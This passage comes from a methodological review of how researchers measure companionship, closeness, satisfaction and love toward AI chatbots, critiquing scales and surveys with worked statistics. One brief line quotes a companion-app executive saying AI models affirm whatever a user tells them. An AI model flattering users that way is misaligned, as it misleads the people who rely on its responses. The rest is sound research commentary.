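| Help | Nearly everyone chooses a high rating, and ratings rise with hours of work use | "[Name] helped me with a personal problem this week" |
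| Intimacy | People who ask many medical or legal questions score highest | "I told [Name] something private because I wanted to talk about it" |
| Reliable alliance | Users give the same rating for unrelated reasons | "I expect to be able to talk to [Name] a year from now" |
| Conflict | Ratings are near zero, but users complain in open comments | "[Name] annoyed me this week" |
| Nurturance | Ratings cluster at both ends of the scale | "I feel that I look after [Name]" |

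Combining the dimensions into a total hides these failures. In the Behavioral Systems Version, the total for support is the average of five scales: companionship, two about receiving comfort and encouragement, and two about giving them. If a user rates a chatbot 4 on companionship and both receiving scales but 1 on both giving scales, the total is 2.8, the same as for a lukewarm friend rated 2.8 on every scale.

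Broad total scores are questionable even for human relationships. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the Social Provisions Version with 714 Portuguese adolescents. A model with nine separate qualities fitted the answers better than one that grouped them under general support and negative interactions, whether the relationship was with a mother, father, best friend or teacher. Studies of chatbots should also report each quality separately.

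### Asking users what an item means

Researchers can use cognitive interviews to find out how respondents understand an item. A respondent answers the item aloud, and the interviewer asks what they took the words to mean, which occasions they had in mind, and why they did not choose a higher or lower number. For a reworded friendship scale, the respondent should answer each item twice, once about a named friend and once about the chatbot, so that the interviewer can compare the explanations.

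On the item about help, a respondent might give both a friend and ChatGPT 7 out of 8, then explain that the friend drove over at midnight when the respondent's car broke down and that ChatGPT fixes their spreadsheets. The ratings match, but the item means something different for ChatGPT. If the respondent instead says that of course ChatGPT helps, because that is what the program is for, the item is trivially true. If the respondent asks how a chatbot could possibly do this, the item is impossible.

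The interviews should include users of both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, because the two groups may read the same words differently. A dozen interviews can reveal a misunderstanding before the researcher pays for a survey of several hundred people, though they can't establish how common it is.

Asking whether items are clear is a weaker test. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, had three educational psychologists review a reworded scale and then tried it on 200 students. The students understood the items when AI chat tools were the source of support. But a clear item can still mean something different from the original, as the example about help shows.

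### A support scale reworded for AI chat tools

Hu began with a 20-item Chinese questionnaire about support from people online and changed the source of support to AI chat tools. Hu warns against treating this as a minor change of wording. For example, "People online show concern for me" became "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for", which is about how the respondent feels rather than what other people do. Hu therefore describes the result as perceived support in an AI context, which is different from support between people.

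The reworded scale did well on the usual statistics. Alpha was 0.94 in the first wave, and the expected four factors fitted well, with a CFI of 0.943 and an RMSEA of 0.040. The CFI compares the researcher's model with one in which the items are unrelated, and values above 0.90 or 0.95 usually count as good. The RMSEA measures how badly the model fits, allowing for its complexity, and values below about 0.06 usually count as good. These figures support the grouping of the new items, but they can't show that the new items measure what the old ones did, because the students answered only the new ones. Hu also found that scores were broadly comparable across three waves of the survey, but that only compares the new scale with itself over time.

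The total score is a poor measure of companionship. Only five of the 20 items concern social companionship, and the rest concern emotional, informational and practical support. Students rate each item from 1 to 5. A student who gets excellent help with homework but no company could give a 5 to every item about information and practical help and a 1 to every other item. That student would score 60 out of 100, which is above the first-wave average of 59. Hu accepts that the scale may also overlap with dependence on AI, emotional attachment to it, or heavy use.

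A high alpha is even less informative than a good fit. *A Digital Human for Delivering a Remote Loneliness and Stress Intervention* measured rapport with Bella, an animated character on a screen, using 20 items from several friendship questionnaires, including the McGill. Alpha was 0.95, but 20 items reach that value with an average correlation between items of only about 0.49. A general liking for Bella could produce such correlations even if no item kept the meaning it had when people rated their friends.

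### Love styles rewritten for AI

Researchers who study romantic love for AI have had similar difficulties. In *Measuring Love Toward AI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies that just replaced "partner" with "AI". Some of the resulting items made no sense, such as those about exchanging gifts or visiting each other's homes. Other studies used measures of brand love, which marketing researchers developed for people's attachment to products. Li and colleagues object that these measures leave out commitment and mostly reflect the quality of the product.

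The Love Attitudes Scale toward AI has new items but is based on an existing theory, John Lee's six love styles from 1973. These are Eros (passionate love), Ludus (playful love), Storge (love based on friendship), Mania (possessive love), Pragma (practical love) and Agape (selfless love).

Pilot studies led to new definitions for two of the love styles. Eros now covers only attraction to the AI's appearance or voice, not passion or excitement. Pragma originally concerned a partner's background, such as family and education, and now concerns how useful the AI is. Mania also became narrower, because only its items about possessiveness remained after the factor analysis. A high Eros score for a chatbot therefore means something different from one for a spouse, even though the scale has the same name.

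The effect is visible in one of the samples, where Li and colleagues also measured passion, intimacy and commitment towards AI with items based on another theory of love. Eros correlated with passion at only 0.28, while Storge, the friendship style, correlated with it at 0.76. New items can also have problems. One Pragma item is about choosing an AI lover for its skills in housework and money management, but most chatbots can only give advice about housework.

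Li and colleagues began with 51 items and kept 24, four for each style. They used three samples from mainland China, with 383, 311 and 205 people. The six-factor model fitted well in the second sample (CFI 0.957, RMSEA 0.050). But only 341 of the 899 participants had ever had a romantic relationship with an AI, and Li and colleagues asked the others to imagine one. Respondents to the original scale for human love could also imagine a relationship, but people who have never had a human partner have at least seen many couples. Someone imagining an AI lover may be reporting little more than an opinion about such relationships.

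In the second sample, the 112 people with experience scored higher on Storge, Eros and Agape, and the 199 without it scored higher on Ludus and Mania. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale can distinguish groups that ought to differ. The differences are also a reason not to substitute imagined answers for ones based on experience.

Mixing the groups can also affect the factor analysis, because a difference between groups creates correlations in the combined sample. If a share *p* of the sample has experience, and the groups differ by *d*₁ and *d*₂ on two scores, the difference adds this amount to the covariance of the scores:

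added covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂

The published test statistics imply that people with experience scored roughly 0.8 standard deviations higher on Storge and 0.9 lower on Ludus. These gaps would produce a correlation of about −0.15 between the two styles even if the styles were unrelated within each group. That is too small to explain the −0.50 in the third sample, but it is a good reason to test the structure separately among people who have had such a relationship.

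Storge matters most for companionship, and it was the weakest of the six factors. It accounted for an average of 42% of the variance in its own items but shared 51% of its variance with another style. By this test it was not clearly separate from that style, although it passed a more lenient test. Li and colleagues blame a ceiling effect, since Storge had the highest average (5.52 out of 7) and the least spread. This is plausible, because a narrow spread weakens correlations. The items are also rather mixed, covering trust in the AI as a confidant, feeling at ease, spending quiet time together and sharing details of daily life. Only the item about quiet time comes close to companionship in Rook's sense.

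### A scale written for machine companionship

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, wrote new items to measure companionship itself, starting from Banks and Li's five-part definition. Banks and a consulting scholar separately wrote items based on earlier literature and on what users say in online forums, then reduced them to 54. After four expert reviewers commented on these, Banks removed all the reverse-worded items and any that did not clearly fit the definition, which left 44.

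Each item completes the phrase "My connection with [Name] ...", with the name of the respondent's own AI companion. This wording keeps respondents focused on the relationship rather than on how good the product is. It also assumes a connection, which someone who occasionally jokes with ChatGPT might not think they have.

For the first sample, Banks recruited 400 people through the survey platform Prolific, 100 users of Character.AI and Replika, and 20 people from Reddit. All were adults who said they interacted with AI for social purposes, and they had to paste in two conversations as evidence. After Banks removed unsuitable responses, 467 people remained. About 75% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion and 20% named a companion app. The rest named a chatbot built into a social platform.

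Banks kept an item only if it loaded at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.40 on any other. After three rounds, 12 items on two factors remained. Banks named the first factor Eudaimonic Exchange, after Aristotle's word for flourishing, and the second Connective Coordination.

| Factor | How the items complete "My connection with [Name] ..." | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic Exchange | "is fulfilling"; "is satisfying"; "is inspiring"; "is collaborative"; "is a purposeful exchange"; "makes me better"; "is meaningful in my life" | 5.32 |
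| Connective Coordination | "is a strong bond"; "involves mutual care"; "involves experiencing things together"; "means focusing on one another"; "involves just being in each other's presence" | 4.25 |

None of the 12 items mentions fun, play or laughter. "Is satisfying" comes closest, but a useful tool can be satisfying too. The scale therefore needs more items to measure companionship as shared enjoyment. All the items about how the relationship develops over time were also dropped.

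Banks then tested the two-factor structure with a new sample of 249 people. The fit was mixed. The CFI was 0.942, which is acceptable, but the RMSEA was 0.098, well above the cut-off of 0.06 that Li and colleagues used. The RMSEA comes from the model's chi-square (χ², its overall misfit), its degrees of freedom (df) and the sample size (*N*):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (*N* − 1))]

The two-factor model has a chi-square of 179.97 with 53 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of 0.098. Because the two factors correlated at 0.77, Banks also tested a one-factor model, which fitted much worse. The article gives that model's RMSEA as 1.015, apparently a misprint, since the reported chi-square values imply about 0.17. Two factors clearly fit better than one, but the high RMSEA suggests that they still miss some of the relationships between items.

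### Whether the scale measures companionship or usefulness

Banks expected people who valued the connection for its own sake to have weaker utilitarian motives, that is, to care less about whether the chatbot was effective, useful or productive. But people who scored higher on Eudaimonic Exchange tended to have stronger utilitarian motives. When Banks used both factors to predict these motives, the standardized coefficient was 0.78 for Eudaimonic Exchange and −0.16 for Connective Coordination.

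The negative coefficient is easy to misread. It compares people who have the same score for Eudaimonic Exchange, and the two factors correlated at 0.70 in this sample. The correlation between Connective Coordination and utilitarian motives, without any adjustment, follows from these figures:

−0.16 + 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.39

People who felt more connected to their chatbot therefore tended to have stronger utilitarian motives. The same calculation gives about 0.67 for Eudaimonic Exchange.

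Banks suggests that machine companionship takes two forms. In the socio-instrumental form, people value both the company and the practical benefits. In the autotelic form, they value being together for its own sake and are less motivated by usefulness. Banks concludes that the definition may need to allow for self-interest. These patterns came from an exploratory analysis and were only partly reproduced in the second sample.

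A simpler explanation is that the wording also fits ordinary work. "Is collaborative", "is a purposeful exchange" and "makes me better" could all describe a good session spent writing a report. Three-quarters of the first sample named a general-purpose chatbot, so many may have had such sessions in mind. Giving the scale to people who use ChatGPT only for work would test this directly. If they also score high on Eudaimonic Exchange, the factor measures something broader than companionship. Connective Coordination would probably better separate these users from people who use chatbots for companionship, since "mutual care" is hard to apply to work tasks.

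*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) again uses data from the same 467 people, so its results are not an independent replication. Sahandi and Banks sorted the respondents into five groups by their patterns of answers. Utilitarian motives were strong in every group and strongest in the one that reported the most companionship. That group averaged 6.95 out of 7 on both Eudaimonic Exchange and utilitarian motives. Sahandi and Banks conclude that people don't have to choose between using a chatbot as a tool and having it as a companion. They may be right, but the result depends partly on the same items about purposeful and collaborative exchange.

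Other checks were more favourable. In the first sample, the two factors together explained 44% of the variance in agreement with a single statement that the chatbot provides companionship. People who described the chatbot as a friend, partner or sibling averaged 4.90 on Connective Coordination, while those who called it an assistant or collaborator averaged 3.18. People who spent more time with the chatbot each week also scored higher on both factors.

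Neither factor was related to how long the person had had the chatbot, but this result is unreliable. Answers ranged up to 533 months, or more than 44 years. With an average of 19 months and a standard deviation of 31, a single answer that high would account for more than half of the variance. Researchers who use this question should check for impossible dates before concluding that the length of the relationship makes no difference.

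The scale had little or no association with loneliness. In the first sample, the two factors explained less than 2% of the variance in loneliness. People who scored higher on Eudaimonic Exchange were slightly less lonely (standardized coefficient −0.17), but Connective Coordination was not associated with loneliness. In the second sample, Banks found no link with either factor. Sahandi and Banks found that membership of the five groups explained 4% of the variance in loneliness, while the feeling that the chatbot met a need for closeness and care explained 34%.

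This means researchers can't use a companionship score as a stand-in for reduced loneliness. It doesn't invalidate the scale, because companionship and loneliness are different, and lonely people may seek out chatbots, which could hide any benefit.

### What a scale loses without reversed items and conflict

Neither Banks's scale nor the one by Li and colleagues has any reverse-worded items, which a person with a high level of what the scale measures should disagree with. Researchers use such items because some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. This tendency raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reversed ones, so it largely cancels out in a scale with equal numbers of both.

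If every item is worded so that agreeing raises the score, people's tendency to agree regardless of content stays in the score and can create correlations with other questionnaires. If this tendency accounts for 15% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, they will correlate at 0.15. This is far too small to explain a correlation of 0.67 between Eudaimonic Exchange and utilitarian motives, but it is similar in size to some of the weaker associations in this field.

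Banks had a good reason for removing the reversed items, because they were not true opposites. Feeling alone, for example, is not the opposite of being together, since someone can chat with a bot all evening and feel alone the whole time. Keeping such an item could have mixed loneliness into a measure of companionship. Reversed items also confuse some respondents, especially when they contain "not". A better option is a simply worded item with the opposite meaning, such as "Talking with [Name] is boring".

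Existing data provide some reassurance that people don't simply agree with every item. The most enthusiastic group in Sahandi and Banks averaged 6.95 on Eudaimonic Exchange, which means that almost everyone chose 7 for almost every item. But the same group averaged only 3.94 on items about whether the chatbot has feelings and consciousness, so they were not marking 7 throughout the survey. In the love scale, Ludus partly serves as a set of reversed items, because someone who is devoted to an AI should disagree that the relationship is "just for fun". Ludus and Storge correlated negatively, as they should if people were reading the items. Neither result rules out a weaker tendency to agree.

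The lack of conflict items is a more serious gap. Because Banks's scale uses a purely positive definition of companionship, it can't distinguish a user with no complaints from one who enjoys the chatbot but feels guilty whenever they log off. A low score is just as ambiguous, since it could come from someone who finds the chatbot dull or someone it upsets every day.

In their work on children, Furman and Buhrmester kept conflict separate from the provisions, because relationships differ in conflict as well as in warmth. The McGill questionnaires also have a separate scale for negative feelings towards a friend, which *Friendship quality* describes in a validation with Brazilian adults. Subtracting conflict from companionship to get one overall score would lose this distinction, because a relationship with a lot of both would get the same score as one with little of either.

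Researchers also need to be careful about combining different negative experiences into one score. Ribeiro and colleagues averaged conflict and punishment, and the resulting score had an alpha of only 0.46 for best friends. Negative experiences with chatbots may vary even more. A forgotten name, a refusal to continue a story and a message that makes the user feel guilty for leaving have little in common except that they are unpleasant. It is safer to ask how often each happened in the past week and report them separately, at least until interviews and factor analysis show which ones belong together.

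## Measuring satisfaction and closeness

When researchers compare chatbots directly with friends or partners, they often ask about satisfaction or closeness, although both can be high without any companionship.

### Three ways to score a relationship

Hendrick's Relationship Assessment Scale has seven questions, which respondents answer from 1 to 5. They rate how well their partner meets their needs, how satisfied they are in general, how the relationship compares with most others, and how far it has met their original expectations. They also rate how much they love their partner, how often they wish they had never started the relationship, and how many problems it has. The researcher reverses the scores for the last two and averages all seven. A high score shows that the respondent judges the relationship favourably, but not why.

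Three of the questions become ambiguous when they are asked about a chatbot. A respondent who compares the relationship "with most" could be thinking of friendships or of other people's relationships with chatbots. A problem could be a quarrel or a software fault. The question about love is ordinary for couples but may puzzle someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend, and many ChatGPT users will never have considered it.

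Aron's Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is quicker because it has only one item. Respondents see seven pairs of circles, with one circle in each pair representing themselves and the other representing the other person. The circles barely touch in the first pair and almost coincide in the last. They choose the pair that best describes the relationship, which gives a score from 1 to 7. Because the item has no words about meals, visits or quarrels, researchers can use it for a chatbot without changing it.

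The drawback is that a respondent's choice of picture doesn't show what they meant by it. Overlap with a friend usually suggests affection and a shared life, but overlap with a chatbot could also mean resemblance. Many chatbots adapt to their user's opinions and style, and some users write the character's personality themselves. Researchers can ask respondents to explain their choice in a sentence, then check whether those who chose the same picture for a friend and a chatbot gave similar reasons.

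The Relationship Closeness Inventory relies much less on feelings. Ellen Berscheid, Mark Snyder and Allen Omoto published it in 1989 and based it on Kelley's account of close relationships, the same one that Smith and colleagues apply to chatbots. It has three parts:

- **Frequency** is the time that the respondent spent alone with the other person on a typical day in the past week.
- **Diversity** is the number of activities, from a list of 38, that the two did alone together that week.
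- **Strength** is the other person's influence on the respondent's plans, decisions and everyday life, which the respondent rates on 34 statements.

The researcher converts each part to a score from 1 to 10 and adds the three, so totals range from 3 to 30. The length of the relationship does not count towards the total.

### How the circles and the inventory can disagree

Nadia, a hypothetical user, talks to a companion app for two hours every evening and has a flatmate she likes but rarely confides in. She rates her relationship with each.

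| Measure | Chatbot | Flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping circles (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Time alone together per day | 120 minutes, score 4 | 200 minutes, score 5 |
| Different activities in the past week | 3 activities, score 3 | 12 activities, score 6 |
| Influence on Nadia | score 4 | score 5 |
| Inventory total (3 to 30) | 11 | 16 |

Nadia scores as much closer to the chatbot on the circles but closer to her flatmate on the inventory. A researcher who used only one measure would reach a firm conclusion and might not realize that the other would have reversed it.

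The disagreement between the circles and the inventory partly reflects a real difference between the two relationships. Nadia feels understood by the chatbot, but her flatmate takes up more of her week and has more effect on what she does. The circles mainly measure how she feels about a relationship, while the inventory measures how much it is part of her life.

The rest comes from the list of activities. Many of the 38, such as preparing a meal or going dancing, require a body. If a text chatbot could take part in only six of the 38, its diversity score could never exceed 4 out of 10, however varied the conversations were. A researcher could report the original score together with a second count of only the activities possible with both a person and a chatbot.

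Time spent with a chatbot can also overstate closeness. If Nadia instead used ChatGPT for work six hours a day, her frequency score would rise to 6, even if she felt no closer to it than to her email program. Researchers should record time spent on companionship separately from time spent on tasks.

The inventory also measures influence in only one direction, so even a score of 30 for a chatbot would not show whether the influence was mutual, as Kelley's definition requires.

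### Why satisfaction depends on expectations

John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued in 1959 that people judge a relationship against a standard. They called this standard the comparison level, meaning the outcome that someone has come to expect from relationships, based on their own experience and what they have seen of other people's. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult later built this idea into the investment model, which in its simplest form gives:

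satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

Rewards are whatever the person enjoys or values in the relationship. Costs include effort, conflict, money and having to fit in with someone else's plans. Two relationships can therefore get the same satisfaction score for different reasons, and the less rewarding one can score higher if its costs are low enough.

Suppose that Nadia's best friend gives her 9 points of rewards and 4 points of costs, for a net outcome of 5. Nadia expects 4 from a good friend, so her satisfaction is 1. The chatbot gives her 5 points of rewards and 1 point of costs, for a net outcome of 4. She expects only 1 from software, so her satisfaction is 3. She is therefore more satisfied with the chatbot, even though she gets more from her friend. If she expected as much from the chatbot as from a good friend, her satisfaction with it would fall to 0.

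The units are invented and nobody can measure rewards this precisely, but the example separates two explanations that a satisfaction score combines. The chatbot may score well because it requires so little of Nadia or because she expected so little of it. The second explanation is especially likely with Hendrick's scale, because two of its seven questions explicitly compare the relationship with a standard, one with what the respondent originally expected and the other with most relationships.

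There is good evidence that users find chatbots undemanding. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, who valued the chatbots for being available, consistent and free of judgment. Scientific American reports on research in which several Replika users described the app as better than real-world friends because it listened and did not judge them. These qualities are partly rewards, but they also spare users the costs of waiting for a reply, coping with someone's bad mood or risking embarrassment.

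Khazanah Research Institute describes a study of almost 3,000 people, some of whom chatted with AI companions as romantic partners. Of those who did, 42% agreed that AI companions were easier to talk to than real people, but only 21% preferred communicating with them. So some people who found chatbots easier to talk to still did not prefer them.

Not all users have low conflict with their chatbots. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi.AI, told Axios that AI models affirm whatever a user tells them, and called this the hardest problem in companion AI. But a user named Kay told Axios that her AI husband sometimes disagrees with her and that they enjoy talking it through. Researchers therefore need to measure conflict rather than assume it is low.

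A survey can ask separately how enjoyable the chatbot is, how much effort or annoyance it involves, and how good the respondent expected it to be. Expectations are the hardest to measure afterwards, because people who are pleased with something may misremember what they expected, so it is better to ask new users before their first conversation. If only people who expected little from the chatbot are more satisfied with it than with a friend, the gap reflects a difference in standards.

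These standards can also change. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, argued in 2011 that machine companions could lower the bar for what people think relationships can be. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, this would lower the comparison level, and people would become more satisfied with the same treatment. Chatbots could also raise the comparison level, since someone who gets used to instant, patient replies at any hour may start to find ordinary friends disappointing. In both cases, a study that followed satisfaction with friends over time would detect a change even if the friends' behavior had not changed.

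### Satisfaction, alternatives and commitment

Thibaut and Kelley proposed a second standard, the comparison level for alternatives, which is the best outcome that a person thinks they could get elsewhere. It helps explain why people stay in relationships they dislike and leave ones they like. Rusbult added investments, which are things that a person has put into a relationship and would lose by leaving, such as shared memories or mutual friends:

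commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives

In studies of human relationships, researchers measure satisfaction, quality of alternatives, and investment with several items each, then estimate how strongly each one predicts commitment. In a 2003 meta-analysis by Benjamin Le and Christopher Agnew, the three together explained nearly two-thirds of the variation in commitment.

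All three have counterparts for a chatbot user. Investments could include months of stored conversations, a character the user has shaped, and subscription fees. Alternatives could be friends, a rival app or an evening of television. A user with few alternatives may use a chatbot heavily without being very satisfied with it. For example, a man who has recently moved to a new city may talk to a chatbot every night because he knows nobody there, and stop once he has made friends. He would score high on the inventory's measure of frequency throughout his first months there.

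There is still little evidence on commitment to chatbots. Sex and Psychology describes a survey of 29 Replika users, aged 16 to 72, who had used the app's romantic setting. The questions were open-ended, and some were about commitment. Such answers can suggest what users regard as an investment or an alternative, but the sample is too small to estimate how much each contributes to commitment.

The usual test of these scales, whether scores predict which relationships last, also works poorly for chatbots. A relationship with a chatbot can end for reasons unrelated to how the user feels. Smith and colleagues mention companies that go bankrupt or face legal trouble, devices that break, and users who can no longer pay the subscription. Even when the app survives, an update can change the companion's personality, and *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when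 this happens. Users can also easily keep an unused app on their phones for years, whereas staying in a marriage usually takes some effort.

Researchers who follow chatbot users should record why a relationship ended and count only the endings that users chose. Otherwise, a satisfaction score may seem not to predict which relationships last simply because a company closed its service. Researchers should also define what it means to continue a relationship, for example as having at least one conversation for company in the past two weeks.

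### The Replika survey

The claim that Replika users feel closer to the chatbot than to their best friend comes from a survey summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, ran the survey with three colleagues and posted it in four Reddit communities for Replika users. After exclusions, 101 volunteers remained. Their average age was 31, and 23% were women.

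Each participant answered three questions about each of eight targets, which appeared on separate pages in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand they often bought, an app they often used, and their Replika. One question used the full set of overlapping circles. The other two were single items from longer scales, answered from 1 to 100: Hendrick's general question about satisfaction, and an item about being able to count on the target "when things go wrong".

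Replika scored higher than six of the seven other targets on closeness, satisfaction and support, with *p* below .002 each time. The close family member scored higher than Replika on all three questions.

The question was about "your close friend", who is not necessarily a best friend. Someone with four close friends could have had any of them in mind. De Freitas described the finding more carefully in an interview with Harvard Gazette (2025), using the phrase "even a close human friend". The question's full wording was "your close friend (other than Replika)", which implies that Replika is already a close friend. This wording probably did little to change committed users' minds, but a neutral phrase such as "a close human friend" would have been safer.

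The list had no separate entry for a human romantic partner, although 37% of participants regarded their Replika as a partner. Many people feel closer to a partner than to a friend, so a comparison with a human partner would have been fairer for this group. In another exploratory analysis, participants in a romantic relationship with their Replika reported more closeness than those who considered it a friend.

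Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how many people rated Replika above the friend. When 101 participants rate both, *p* equals .002 if the average difference between their two ratings is 0.32 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 62% of participants would rate Replika higher and 38% would rate the friend higher. The real gap was somewhat larger, because *p* was below .002, but a sizable minority could still have rated the friend higher.

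A high rank could also reflect weak human ties. Participants felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggested that participants may have been more reclusive and more interested in technology than average. If their friendships were unusually distant, Replika could have ranked above them with a fairly ordinary score. Comparing participants' ratings of their friends with those of similar people who don't use Replika would help test this.

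The researchers tried to correct for loyal volunteers by matching the sample's demographics to those of an earlier study. Matching by characteristics such as age and gender can't remove differences in loyalty, because a 30-year-old who posts in a Replika forum may have little in common with one who deleted the app after a week. The researchers accepted that their participants might be especially loyal, but argued that Replika users are worth studying as a subculture. That defence is reasonable as long as nobody generalizes the ranking to all chatbot users.

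Two of the three measures were also narrower than their names suggest. The support item covered help in a crisis, not company. The satisfaction measure used one item from Hendrick's scale and omitted the others, including the questions about problems and regret that might have revealed mixed feelings. None of the three directly measured enjoyable time together, so the survey can't show that Replika was a better companion, in Rook's sense, than a friend.

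For the published chart, the researchers multiplied each circles score by 100/7 to put it on the same axis as the other questions. The lowest possible closeness score is therefore about 14, while the lowest possible satisfaction score is 1. This makes closeness look higher than satisfaction and support at the lower end, but it does not affect comparisons between Replika and a friend on the same question.

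### ChatGPT users and a broader sample of teenagers

By contrast, ChatGPT users in a similar study consistently ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, according to De Freitas. If the list again included acquaintances and strangers, ChatGPT ranked below them too.

De Freitas concludes that regular users of AI companions feel especially close to the technology. The comparison between Replika and ChatGPT users supports a difference between the two groups, but it can't show that Replika's design caused it, because people who want a relationship are more likely to choose Replika. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning people who want company to one of the two products, or at least by comparing Replika users with people who regularly use ChatGPT for company.

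The average for ChatGPT users may also hide a small group who feel very close to it, like the people in Banks's samples who named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. Researchers should report the full distribution of answers to the circles, not only the mean. If 95% of users choose the first pair and 5% choose the sixth, the mean is 1.25, and a reader could not tell from it that anyone felt close to the chatbot.

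A broader sample gives a less dramatic picture than the Replika forums. De Freitas cites a nationally representative survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Some 31% rated conversations with AI as at least as satisfying as those with human friends. The question was about conversations, not relationships, so a teenager who gave this answer could still value their friendships much more.

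### Comparing chatbots with human partners

Replika's users each rated every target, whereas *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared three separate groups of 50 adults recruited through Prolific: people in a relationship with a human partner who lived nearby, people in a long-distance relationship, and people in a relationship with a chatbot. The long-distance group is useful because these couples also depend on technology for much of their contact. If chatbots differed from nearby partners but not from distant ones, physical presence might explain the difference.

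All three groups answered the same questions, but for one group "chatbot" replaced "partner". The questions were Hendrick's seven on satisfaction, eight on intimacy and six on loneliness, all answered on 7-point scales. The intimacy questions covered empathic responses and disclosure by both sides, following a model in which closeness grows as one person confides and the other responds with understanding.

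Masterson and colleagues dropped the question about love from the satisfaction scale because it had a low loading in the factor analysis. This is a normal statistical decision, but it removed the question on which human partners and chatbots might differ most. If people with human partners averaged 6.5 on love and those with chatbots averaged 4.5, while their other answers were the same, the seven-item averages would differ by 0.29 points and the six-item averages would be equal. Masterson and colleagues do not report the answers by group, so the actual effect could have been smaller or even in the other direction. They also do not report separate loadings for each group, which would show whether the love question had a low loading for everyone or only for chatbot users.

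Average intimacy was 5.70 out of 7 for chatbots, 6.16 for long-distance partners and 6.18 for partners who lived nearby. The chatbot score was significantly lower than both partner scores, which did not differ significantly from each other. The published standard errors imply that the gap was about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference.

Satisfaction in the chatbot group did not differ significantly from that in the groups with long-distance partners (*p* = .73) or nearby partners (*p* = .58) in a regression that adjusted for intimacy, age and loneliness. People who reported more intimacy were more satisfied (standardized coefficient 0.56), and this association did not differ significantly between groups. Masterson and colleagues conclude that relationships with chatbots can be about as satisfying as those with human partners.

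The researchers also describe the study as exploratory and note that participants had chosen these relationships, which may have affected their satisfaction. The screening made this selection stronger, because participants had to confirm that their relationship was intimate. The chatbot group therefore represents people who already have an intimate relationship with a chatbot, not chatbot users in general. The researchers call for studies that can establish the direction of cause and effect between loneliness and relationships with AI.

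Chatbot users were also older, averaging 39 compared with 32 for people with nearby partners, so the researchers adjusted for age. They planned to include only relationships of between 7 and 18 months. But the average was about 24 months for long-distance couples and 22 for the others, so some relationships must have been longer than the limit.

The open-ended answers include information that the satisfaction score doesn't measure. One participant called the chatbot "a friend for life", while another called it a "private support tool". These are very different relationships, even if both people were satisfied. Of the 50 chatbot users, 27 were interested in a physical version of their companion. People can be satisfied with a chatbot as software and still want something more like a person.

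### Whether the satisfaction result shows equality

The regression compares people who reported the same level of intimacy, which is a sensible way to test whether chatbots have some advantage or disadvantage apart from intimacy. But it can't show whether chatbot users are as satisfied overall as other people, because the chatbot users reported less intimacy and intimacy was strongly associated with satisfaction.

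The published figures give an idea of what the adjustment may have hidden. The gap in intimacy between chatbots and nearby partners is 0.48 points, or about 0.54 standard deviations in the whole sample. Multiplying this by the coefficient for intimacy gives the expected gap in satisfaction:

0.54 × 0.56 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

Chatbot users would therefore be about 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied than people with nearby partners, if the groups differed only in intimacy and the coefficient captures the effect of intimacy on satisfaction. This estimate is rough because other differences between the groups, such as age or loneliness, could enlarge or cancel the gap. Comparing the groups' unadjusted average satisfaction would be the simplest check, but Masterson and colleagues do not report those averages.

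The model is also hard to interpret because it allows the effect of intimacy to vary between groups. The coefficient for a group is then the difference at an intimacy score of zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, unless the researchers first centre the scores, usually by subtracting the mean. Masterson and colleagues do not say whether they centred the scores, so it is unclear which users the *p*-values of .73 and .58 apply to.

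Even an unadjusted comparison would have been too imprecise to show that the groups were equal. With 50 people per group, a study would detect a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations only about a third of the time. If the two sample averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 0.39 standard deviations in each direction. A *p*-value of .73 means the study did not find a difference, which is much weaker than finding that there is none.

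To show that two groups are about equally satisfied, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the actual difference lies entirely within that margin. If the margin is 0.3 standard deviations, two groups of 50 could not pass even with identical averages, because the interval would extend about 0.33 standard deviations in each direction. The study would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing if the groups truly don't differ.

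A study needs fewer participants if it asks the same people about both a friend and a chatbot. If satisfaction with the two correlates at 0.5, about 95 people would give the same chance of passing. But this design excludes people who have a chatbot and no close friend, for whom the comparison may matter most. It also encourages respondents to rate one relationship against the other, so researchers should randomize the order and check whether the first ratings alone lead to the same conclusion.

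## Measuring responsiveness and reciprocity

People feel close to a friend or partner partly because they perceive that person as responsive. Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson (2025), in *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale*, describe a large body of research in which people who perceive more responsiveness from their partners have better relationships. Chatbots can also score well on perceived responsiveness. Reciprocity is harder to study because a questionnaire for chatbot users covers only the user's side of the relationship.

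### The intimacy process model

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed the intimacy process model in 1988. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) describes it as a sequence in which a speaker reveals something personal, a listener responds with words, expressions or a disclosure of their own, and the speaker interprets the response. The exchange feels intimate if the speaker feels understood (the listener has grasped the speaker's situation and feelings), validated (the listener accepts and values the speaker) and cared for (the listener shows affection and concern).

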